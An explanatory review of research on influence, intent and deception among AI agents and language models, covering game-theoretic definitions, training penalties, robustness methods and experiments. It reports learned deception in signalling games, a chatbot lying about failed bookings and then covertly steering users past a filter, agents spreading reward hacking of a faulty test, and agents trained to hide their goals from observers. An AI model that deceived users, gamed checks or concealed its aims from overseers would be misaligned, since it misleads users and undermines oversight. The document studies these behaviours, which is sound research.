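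A low influence score does not rule out intent, though. The leader in the earlier example always goes right because it gets a reward only when the follower goes right. The mutual information between their actions is zero, but the leader still intends the follower's move, because going left would be just as good for the leader if the follower were certain to go right anyway. To rule out intent, we would need to show that the leader could not have changed the follower's behaviour, so potential influence is the more relevant measure.

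Even potential influence isn't decisive, because intent depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He causes the death he wanted, but not intentionally. Conversely, a leader that presses a disconnected switch, believing it locks the follower out, intends to lock the follower out but has no influence.

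### How deception combines influence, intent and belief

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception with three conditions. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the signaller does not believe it.

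They define belief by behaviour, so identifying a belief doesn't require looking inside the agent. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would have after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

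In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the attacker attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points for defending but would get only 1 for an honest retreat, because the attacker would then attack. If the attacker were guaranteed not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it intends its defence to prevent the attack. The attacker behaves as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller knows that it is weak, so it deceives the attacker.

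This deception doesn't show up in a record of their actions. The signaller always defends, so its social influence reward and the mutual information between the two agents' actions are both zero, although its capacity to influence the attacker is 1 bit.

Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers in this game and in a second one, where only the signaller can see a number between 0 and 2 and a receiver bets on what it is. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The receiver's best policy is to trust every message, because lies are rare. In both games, the target kept a fixed policy while the signaller learned.

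The experiments compared ordinary training with two ways of preventing deception. A path-specific objective removes the effect of the signaller's choice on the target's decision during training. A shield checks each candidate policy against the definition of deception in every possible setting, and training keeps the best honest policy found so far.

| Training method | Attack game | Number game |
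|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Honest, but learns nothing useful |
| Shield | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The path-specific objective failed in the number game because the signaller can only get any reward by influencing the receiver. Removing influence prevents deception, but it also prevents teaching, persuasion and coordination. A test that includes intent and belief can distinguish deception from these other kinds of influence.

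The experiments are a proof of concept, using one-step games whose best policies are easy to work out by hand. The shield needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every setting may be impossible in a larger game.

The definition has a gap because it requires the signaller to intend the target's decision but not the false belief. Suppose a third party has told an attacker that a strong signaller is weak, so the attacker sends a small force. The signaller knows this and openly draws the force to the left gate instead of the right. It intentionally causes the attacker's decision to send a small force to the left, so it meets all three conditions, even though the third party told the lie.

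Other definitions avoid this by requiring the deceiver to produce the false belief. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title (2025) draws on studies of animal signalling and requires that the false belief benefit the deceiver. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 7 of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

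### Do Intended Cooperation Values measure intent?

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces an influence measure called Intended Cooperation Values, which credits an agent for its effect on its teammates' policies. The measure adapts the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's payoff among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average increase in the payoff when that member joins the team, taken over every order in which the members could join.

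For an Intended Cooperation Value, the members' actions take effect one at a time, in random order. After agent i's action, we look at the agents whose actions have not yet taken effect and measure how much their policies have changed. One version measures the change in their certainty, where agent j's certainty is

log |Aⱼ| − H(Aⱼ)

|Aⱼ| is the number of actions available to agent j, and H(Aⱼ) is the entropy of its policy. Certainty is zero when all actions are equally likely and highest when the agent is sure to take one of them. Agent i's value is the average change over time steps and orders, summed over the agents still waiting. Another version measures whether agents' policies become more alike.

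Suppose the follower is equally likely to approach the apple or stay away until the leader acts. If the leader stands aside, the follower approaches with probability 0.9. If the leader stands guard, the follower stays away with probability 0.9. In both cases, the follower's certainty rises from 0 to 0.531 bits. It would rise by the same amount if the leader slipped and blocked the path, so the size of the rise doesn't show whether the leader meant to help, meant to threaten or acted by accident.

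The researchers have a reason for the name. They argue that an agent that opens a door just as its teammate goes another way still deserves credit for intending to help. Their measure gives this credit because it is based on how the open door would change the teammate's policy, not on where the teammate went. In this respect it resembles intent, which doesn't depend on success. But the calculation doesn't compare the agent's action with an alternative or include what the agent gains from the effect. It measures an effect on teammates' policies, and treating that effect as evidence of intention is an interpretation.

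In a foraging game, three agents had to surround the same apple and pick it up together. Agents that made their teammates more certain also tended to raise their teammates' expected returns. In a game of tag, predators made their prey more certain by approaching, apparently because the prey then fled, but the prey's expected return fell. The researchers acknowledge that the certainty-based value may reflect both positive and negative contributions.

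They also equate the change in certainty with the mutual information between an agent's action and its teammate's. That can't hold in general, because mutual information is never negative, but an action can make a teammate less certain. In one of their football matches, opponents made the ball player less certain just before it scored.

### Inferring intent without knowing the utility

Unlike Intended Cooperation Values, the formal definitions of intent require the agent's utility function, which is rarely available for a trained neural network. The training reward is an obvious but unreliable substitute. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end.

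Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version of the test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The CoinRun agent kept running when the coin was within easy reach, so it was not running just to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

The behavioural test provably agrees with the utility-based definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every intervention and switches to an alternative whenever the alternative is equally good. The switching requirement matters for the leader that wants the follower to go right. If the follower is certain to go right anyway, both of the leader's moves are equally good, and a leader that keeps going right out of habit would appear to have no intention.

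The test was also applied to the language model GPT-4, using changes to the prompt as interventions. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user to seek emergency help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

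In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The added sentence names the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognized what it was translating. Or GPT-4 may have understood all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. Each case is a single conversation, so the cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it works.

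### Intended compared with what?

The test also depends on which alternatives we consider. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 points to the rescuer, and the effort of either rescue subtracts 1 point. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin a pair of shoes worth 10.5 points. Saving George is the best option, with 9 points against 8.5 for saving Tom and Jim.

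The rescuer intends to save George when the alternative is doing nothing. When the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, the rescuer intends to protect the shoes, because saving two people would be worth 19 points if the shoes were safe.

The choice of comparison matters in the warehouse too. Suppose robot two could take a longer route that never obstructs robot one, but would lose 1.5 points instead of 1 by doing so. Compared with staying put, robot two patrols to make repairs, but if the alternative is the longer route, it chooses the shorter one to save half a point. It still doesn't intend the obstruction, but the second comparison shows that it could have avoided it by giving up only half a point.

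Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend letting the analyst choose the alternatives to an action. They suggest comparing the action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, and including the option that society considers right. Hammond et al. and Ward et al. also leave the set of alternatives to the analyst. Judgments about intent still depend on that choice, even though it is now explicit, so a claim about intent is incomplete unless it names the alternatives.

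### When influence is itself the goal

The test has a different problem with agents trained on the social influence reward. Suppose a leader cares only about this reward and guards the apple to earn it. To check whether it intends the follower to turn back, we guarantee that the follower turns back whatever the leader does. But then the leader has no influence and earns nothing from any action. No alternative is as good as guarding was, so the test implies that the leader did not intend the follower to turn back, even though it guarded the apple only to change the follower's behaviour.

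The leader is rewarded for making a difference to what the follower does, which it can't do if the outcome is guaranteed. We could guarantee the reward instead, but that would show only that the leader acts to get its reward. It is better to add a variable for how far the follower's action probabilities shift, and hold that fixed. Every action then earns the leader the same reward, so the leader does intend to shift the follower's behaviour. It doesn't intend any particular direction, because it is rewarded equally for attracting the follower and for frightening it away.

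This assumes that the leader's goal is the reward it was trained on, and the CoinRun agent shows that this isn't safe to assume. The influencer in Cleanup, which moved only to go after apples, may have been signalling to the others or may have learned a habit that earned influence during training. The behavioural test would be to make the other agents ignore its movements and see whether it starts wandering again.

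But an agent whose policy is frozen can change its behaviour only in response to something it observes. If it can't tell that the others are ignoring it, it will carry on as before, whatever its reasons were. Retraining it among unresponsive agents would let it adapt, but that would produce a new policy, whose behaviour would be evidence about what the reward encourages rather than why the old policy acted as it did. Ward and colleagues don't consider agents trained to be influential, but they accept that their behavioural definition is most appropriate for systems that adapt as a rational agent would.

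## How can training limit influence?

Sometimes a designer wants agents to have less influence on one another. Suppose only the leader can see where an apple is. If the follower is a rival, the designer may want the leader's movements to reveal as little as possible about the apple's location. If the follower is a teammate, it should cope when the leader breaks down and heads the wrong way. And if the leader could get more reward by changing what the follower likes, the designer may want to remove that incentive.

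These aims call for different changes to training. To hide a goal, the designer limits how much the leader's actions depend on that goal. To protect the follower, the designer limits how much the follower's actions depend on what it sees. To remove a reason for manipulation, the designer changes which effects count towards the leader's reward, but this may not reduce the leader's measured influence at all.

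### Revealing or hiding a goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, study two players, Alice and Bob. Each episode has a goal that only Alice knows, and Bob has to infer it by watching her. Alice knows whether Bob is a friend or a rival, but she trains alone and has no model of him. She maximizes

E[r] + β · I(A;G|S)

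Here r is her own reward, and the mutual information measures how much her action A reveals about the goal G to someone who already sees her state S. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative β penalizes her for it.

To see how she can compute this, write π_g(a|s) for her policy when the goal is g. By definition, the information is

Σ p(s) Σ p(g|s) Σ π_g(a|s) log [π_g(a|s) / p(a|s)]

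The sum over actions is a KL divergence, and p(s)p(g|s) is the same as p(g)p(s|g), so

I(A;G|S) = Σ p(g) Σ p(s|g) D(π_g ‖ π₀)

The base policy π₀ is the average of Alice's policies over all goals. She can estimate the information by playing many episodes and averaging the divergence at each step. The social influence reward has the same form, with the leader's action in place of the goal and the follower's action in place of Alice's.

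To compute π₀, Strouse and colleagues weight each goal by how common it is overall rather than by how likely it is given Alice's state. The formula therefore overstates the information when her state already reveals the goal. If Alice has walked almost all the way to the left-hand goal, an observer learns hardly anything new from her last step, but the formula still counts that step as informative.

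The effect of β is easy to calculate in a one-step game. An apple is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the leader gets 1 point for finding it. If the leader goes to the correct side with probability q, its expected reward is q and its action reveals 1 − H(q) bits. With β at 0 or 1, the best choice is q = 1, which reveals the full bit. With β = −1, the best choice is q = 2/3, which reveals only 0.082 bits. The leader and a rival that copies it then each find the apple two-thirds of the time instead of always.

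In longer games, Alice's policy determines both what she reveals in each state and which states she reaches. The update at step t therefore has two terms:

Â · ∇log π_g(aₜ|sₜ) + β · ∇D(π_g ‖ π₀)

Here ∇ is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters increases a quantity fastest. Â measures how much better than expected the episode went from this step on, counting both rewards and β times the divergence at each step. Through the first term, Alice can learn to avoid a junction where she would have to reveal her goal, while the second term changes how much her choice at the junction reveals.

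Strouse and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the top left and top right corners. The correct goal was worth 1 point and the wrong one −1. With β = 0.025, Alice usually moved towards the correct side on her first step. With β = −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes are equally short, so she could hide the goal without taking longer to reach it.

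They then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to reach the same goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide the goal than when she had learned to share it, and she reached it first more often, by a similar margin. With β = 0, the results fell in between, closer to those for sharing. They trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported the best one, so the results describe a capable observer.

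In the second game, each player has to pick up a key before entering a goal and can carry only one key. Alice can take a key that fits the correct door, or hide her goal by taking a master key that opens both doors, but the master key is on a longer route. Bob has a shorter path to the doors, so he can win if he learns the goal early. With β at 0 or 0.25, Alice took the shortest route, and Bob won or tied about 100% of the time. With β = −0.25, she took the master key from about half of her starting positions, and Bob won or tied much less than half the time. Alice trained alone, where the detour only reduced her reward, so she learned to take it because of the information penalty.

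### What an observer can do with the information

If the information is zero, Alice follows the same policy whatever the goal is, so no observer can infer the goal from her behaviour better than by chance. But she also can't pursue the goal. On the grid, she would reach the correct corner no more often than a player who didn't know which one it was. A useful agent usually has to reveal its goal eventually, so the penalty mainly delays when it does so.

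High information does not guarantee that an observer will understand. It limits how well any observer could do, but a particular observer may do much worse. Suppose the leader moves twice, repeating its first move if the apple is on the left and switching if it is on the right. The two moves together reveal the apple's position exactly, but a follower that remembers only the latest move learns nothing. Strouse and colleagues make the same point about an observer with limited computing power.

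The right measure also depends on what the observer can see. If Bob sees a robot's position but not the forces at its joints, the relevant quantity is I(S;G), the information Alice's states give about her goal. This is harder to optimize because it requires counting how often she visits each state under each goal. On the grid, where each move has a predictable result, both versions led to similar policies.

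### Teams that survive a bad teammate

A follower that relies on its leader does well until the leader fails. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces a method called MIR3 that reduces this reliance. It changes the team's reward at each step to

r − λ · I(h;a)

where h is what the agents have observed and done so far, a is their joint action and λ is a weight. The method uses the whole history because a faulty agent can mislead others indirectly, by changing the state they observe.

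Suppose a reliable leader always goes to the apple, and the follower gets 1 point for finding it. With λ = 1, the calculation is the same as for the leader that hides its goal, so the follower does best by copying the leader two-thirds of the time. While the leader is reliable, the follower averages a third of a point less per round than it would by always copying. If the leader turns hostile and always goes to the wrong side, the follower still finds the apple a third of the time, whereas a follower that always copied would never find it.

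The information penalty also equals the average KL divergence of the agents' policy from their overall mix of actions, so it discourages them from deviating from their usual behaviour. This can help in StarCraft, where moving towards enemies and attacking them is usually a good idea whatever a teammate does.

MIR3 never trains against hostile agents, but the paper offers a proof that it improves a lower bound on robustness. The quantity it bounds, J, combines the team's ordinary performance with its worst-case performance, averaged over every possible set of hostile members. J also includes a bonus for random behaviour. The result is

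J ≥ Σₜ E[r − λ · I(h;a)]

The proof assumes that hostile agents want exactly the opposite of what the team wants, and that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible sets of hostile agents. The paper acknowledges that the second assumption may fail and that the bound can be loose. The proof also drops the reward earned under attack, which is valid only if that reward can't be negative. The bound therefore serves more as a motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee, and the evidence for MIR3 comes mainly from its experiments.

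The experiments used six StarCraft tasks and two standard learning algorithms. After training each team, the researchers froze its policy and trained one member to make the team lose. The original tasks were unwinnable with one member turned hostile, so the researchers gave each team an extra unit. MIR3 teams held up better than teams from four methods that prepare for hostile agents during training. Under attack, ordinary teams often followed the hostile unit or moved about without shooting, while MIR3 teams more often kept concentrating their fire on one enemy. MIR3 teams performed no worse when there was no attack.

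The researchers also trained ten robots to gather in one place, then tested them in a real arena two metres across. With a hostile robot among them, MIR3 robots earned 14.29% more reward than those trained with the best competing method. In simulation, robots trained with other methods gathered tightly and waited for the hostile robot, which never joined them, while MIR3 robots chased it.

MIR3 also adds only 3% to 17% to training time. But it is a general precaution, and the paper notes that training directly against known threats may work better if a team faces only one or a few of them.

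### Cutting the path through another's preferences

A designer may also want to remove an agent's reason to influence others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers "delicate" variables, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. It proposes training the agent so that it gains nothing by changing these variables. The designer then doesn't have to decide which beliefs a person ought to have.

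Take a recommender that shows a user one article today and another tomorrow, and gets a point for each click. Today's article may also change the user's taste. The causal diagram is

A → C₁

A → P → C₂

where A is today's choice of article, C₁ and C₂ are the clicks today and tomorrow, and P is the user's taste tomorrow. The recommender has a possible reason to control the user's taste because a path runs from its decision through P to a reward. Without such a path, it couldn't intend to change P in the sense defined by Ward and colleagues either.

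Suppose the user clicks on a varied article today with probability 0.6 and on a sensational one with probability 0.5. The sensational article also gives the user a taste for more, which raises the probability of a click tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.9. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the user's taste were what it would have been after a default action, here showing the varied article.

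| Today's article | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Sensational | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The ordinary objective favours the sensational article because of its effect on the user's taste. The path-specific objective ignores that effect and favours the varied one. In general, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

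E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where U is the total reward, ā is the default action and Z(ā) is the value the protected variable would take after it.

Suppose the sensational article gets a click today with probability 0.7. Its path-specific value rises to 1.2, so the recommender shows it and still changes the user's taste. The recommender no longer gains from the change, but it influences the user as much as before. Path-specific objectives therefore help only if the protected variable is stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident.

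The choice of default can matter too. In another example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Going the long way is worth 1 point, and pushing the person into a river and then taking the short path is worth 10. If the default is that the person stays on the path, the short path looks worthless and the agent goes the long way. If the default is that the person ends up in the river, the short path looks worth 10 points, and the agent keeps trying to take it even though it is still blocked.

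Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the default. The designer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the protected variable normally changes, or assume it stays the same. They tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten user types and ten article types, protecting users' preferences but not their loyalty to the service. Each version reduced the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before.

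But preferences still drifted, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even when the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

### What the designer has to know

To use a path-specific objective, the designer has to know which variables matter and which ones affect which. If the diagram omits a path through the user's taste, the agent can still benefit from that path. The designer also has to decide which variables to protect, which is partly a moral question. The designer must then observe those variables at least in part, and beliefs are hard to observe.

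Finally, the designer has to predict what would have happened after the default action, and over several steps, experiments alone can't settle this. Suppose today's recommendation affects the user's loyalty, and loyalty affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's taste. The objective combines the clicks that follow from the loyalty produced by the actual recommendation with the taste that would have followed from the loyalty produced by the default. No real user can be in both conditions at once, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions about how the effects combine.

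### Penalizing false beliefs

More recent work on language models penalizes a harmful result of influence directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model playing a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Natasha Jaques, the lead author of the social influence paper, is one of the authors. The penalty is belief misalignment:

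(distance of final beliefs from the truth − distance of initial beliefs from the truth) / number of statements by the seller

Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If a misleading statement raises this to 90%, belief misalignment is 0.4. If an honest statement lowers it to 10%, belief misalignment is −0.4. A measure of how far beliefs move, regardless of direction, would give 0.4 in both cases.

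People rated 60 dialogues for deception, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with a measure that ignores direction. The training results below come from the house task. Belief misalignment is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
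| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the belief misalignment score by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model, which does not mean that the model made 77.6% fewer deceptive statements. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, with standard deviations above 0.2, though Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss of task performance. Greater honesty may explain part of this fall, since a truthful seller will persuade fewer buyers to view an unsuitable house. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment less, but with almost no loss of reward.

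The penalty also does not cover false beliefs that the seller benefits from but did not create. If the buyer already wrongly believes that the house has a garage, a seller that avoids the subject leaves the belief as false as before, so belief misalignment is zero.

### When influence moves elsewhere

An agent that can no longer use one kind of influence may learn another that the penalty doesn't cover. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this in chatbots trained on approval from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded.

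Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter caught open lies much more reliably than this kind of steering, so training could still reinforce it.

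Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop a therapy chatbot from encouraging harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

These experiments show that influence can shift to another channel, but they used only simulated users and small models. The information penalties above may have the same weakness, though this is an argument rather than an experimental result. If Alice could also send messages, a penalty on what her movements reveal would not stop her from revealing the goal in a message. Strouse and colleagues could not test this because their games had no messages.

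Designers who want a broader measure of manipulation may find that there is no single quantity to measure. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared language models in six multi-agent environments and found that a model's tendency to manipulate varied across tasks. The paper therefore argues that testing for one kind of manipulation in one environment is inadequate. By the same reasoning, a training penalty that works in one environment may fail in another, although the paper's conclusions concern evaluation, not training.

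### What a team can lose

Limiting influence can also reduce useful coordination within a team. In the number game that Sahbane and colleagues tested, a path-specific objective prevented deception but left the signaller unable to learn anything useful. MIR3 has a similar drawback. In a StarCraft task with four units against three, raising λ to 0.0005 made the team more robust and even slightly improved its ordinary performance. Above that value, performance collapsed with or without an attack because the agents could no longer use what they had observed. The penalty covers an agent's entire history, so it discourages the agent from responding to enemies as well as to unreliable teammates.

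Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. They let agents rely on one another but regularly disrupt their interaction during training. Each episode, they split the team at random into two groups and disrupt the link between them in two ways:

- They hide the parts of each agent's observations that carry the most information about the other group's actions.
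- Some of the time, they replace the smaller group's actions with those that share the least information with the other group's actions.

In StarCraft, the replacement actions usually made units retreat. Teams trained by earlier robust methods did much worse under this disruption than under the attacks they had trained for, which suggests that they needed the interaction to win. But a retreating unit also stops fighting, so some of the losses may come from missing firepower.

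Teams trained with the disruption learned to work around it. When a medical unit was driven away, wounded units walked over to it for treatment and then returned to the fight. In a battle with eight units, one of them disabled, these teams won 88.4% of the time. When Lee and colleagues added random noise to the selected observations instead of hiding them, the win rate was 78.1%. In one task, however, teams did best when at most one agent was cut off from the others in training, because stronger attacks made it hard to learn anything.

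Language models may face the same trade-off without any special training. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave one member of a team the worst possible answer to a survival exercise and told it to sabotage the group, but the team's performance hardly suffered. The researchers had also found that such teams make poor use of their experts. They hypothesize that both results occur because discussion dilutes any opinion far from the group's, whether it comes from a saboteur or an expert.

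### Agents that are harder to understand

An agent that hides its goal from rivals may also hide it from the people responsible for it. Strouse and colleagues argue that agents trained to share their goals should be easier for people to understand, predict and explain. If so, changing the sign of β should make them harder to understand. But the experiments don't test this on people. Bob was a neural network that practised against one Alice for 200,000 steps, and a human supervisor might notice different clues.

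A designer could also unintentionally make an agent's goal harder to infer. Strouse and colleagues note that an earlier method for sharing knowledge between tasks keeps each task's policy close to a common base policy, much as a negative β does. MIR3 has a similar side effect. If an agent's history includes its goal, its actions can't reveal more about the goal than they reveal about the whole history. MIR3's penalty on what actions reveal about the history makes the agent harder to mislead, but it therefore also lowers the limit on how much an observer can learn about the goal. How much this matters to a person watching a team of robots is an open question.

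## How much do language-model agents influence one another and their users?

The agents in most of the experiments so far choose among a handful of moves, and a designer can read the probability of each move from the agent's network. A language-model agent acts by writing text. Its answers, explanations and code enter another agent's prompt, and any of them can change what that agent writes next. There are too many possible replies to list the probability of each, so researchers usually run the same prompt several times, sort the replies into a few outcomes, such as yes and no, and count how often each occurs.

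Estimating a reply's probability by counting how often it appears is imprecise when there are few runs. If a model answers yes half the time, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. A reply with a probability of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten runs.

Language-model agents are easy to experiment on. A released model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from one run to the next, and an experimenter can change one line of its prompt and keep the rest. Because the experimenter decides what the agent sees, a common cause can't explain the result. Experimenters can't repeat a run on the same person in this way, so to measure an agent's influence on users, they can randomize what it recommends to each of many people.

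### One message from a dissenting peer

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how far a single message moves a model. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models sorted texts into two classes: positive or negative statements, yes or no answers to common-sense questions, and sarcastic or literal claims. The experiment has two rounds:

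1. Two models, a judge and a peer, label the same text independently, and each explains its choice.
2. If the labels differ, the judge sees its own answer and the peer's, then labels the text again.

Each round runs ten times per text. For a label y, the shift is

p(y after the peer argues for y) − p(y alone)

The influence score adds the positive shifts towards each of the two labels. Suppose a judge working alone calls a text sarcastic in 2 runs out of 10. A peer that argues for "sarcastic" raises this to 9, a shift of 0.7. A peer that argues for "literal" raises that label from 8 runs to 10, a shift of 0.2. The score is 0.9, and it would be 1 if the judge always agreed with the peer. Negative shifts, where the judge moves further from the peer's answer, count separately as backfiring.

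The scores exceeded 0.5 for most pairs of large models. They depended more on the listener (the judge) than on the speaker (the peer). Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across judges and 0.10 across peers. Each figure comes from four models on three tasks, so some of the spread reflects the tasks.

Judges that labeled texts consistently could still be influenced. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet its average influence score as a judge on that task was 0.89. Across models and tasks, more consistent judges tended to be easier to influence, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Repeated runs of one prompt measure how random a model is, not how it responds when the prompt changes.

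Model size also predicted influence poorly. When large and small models from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones about as much as the large ones influenced them, or more. Only the small Qwen model had little effect on its larger counterpart.

The influence score can depend heavily on whether the judge's prompt includes its own earlier answer. When Llama 70B disagreed with Qwen 72B about sarcasm, Qwen's score was 0.13. It rose to 0.76 when Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's earlier answer from its prompt. The same change left Llama's score at 0.53 with Qwen as its peer.

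The content of the message also matters, although the listener accounts for more of the variation. In another check, the researchers swapped the two answers, so that each judge saw the peer's answer as its own and its own as the peer's. Llama's score with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B as its peer fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and GPT-OSS's score rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to the explanations GPT-OSS had written, whichever agent they were attributed to.

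The second prompt adds the peer's message and also asks the judge to reconsider. But labels hardly changed when the peer agreed with the judge, so the disagreement must cause most of the shift. The comparison between mixed pairs and pairs of identical models is less reliable, because a model can disagree with a copy of itself only on texts where its own answers vary. The texts for identical pairs were therefore different and more ambiguous.

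A large shift isn't necessarily bad. Accuracy improved most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally declined on sentiment, where judges working alone had clearer evidence.

### When a teammate cheats

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a harmful influence, the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test.

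Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model used in the first 14 experiments.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The records came from live teammates, so Vaid did not control which agents saw a cheat. Teammates also worked on the same problem, which may have led several of them to cheat independently, as the lamp guided both the leader and the follower in the earlier example.

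In a later experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. The last column below shows how much information the record carries about an agent's choice if half the agents see no cheat and half see one.

| Model | No cheat shown | One | Three | Bits from the first cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 0.13 |

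Here the difference between columns is an effect of exposure. For Luna it is 52 percentage points, much less than the 90-point difference between the two groups in the live teams. Luna cheated most often, but exposure to a single cheat influenced GPT-4.1 most, because Luna already cheated in 44% of cases without that exposure.

Part of that high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, single agents that saw this sentence but no cheat broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence broke it in 4 of 68.

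A teammate's cheat could influence an agent in two ways, by showing a method that passes the test and by carrying a label that suggests the method is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by changing the label while keeping the code the same. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label has its own effect, but copying remained common. Rejection did not stop the spread either. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

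A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule helped more, but only if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

The influence carried over to new work mainly through the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem with an empty record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty.

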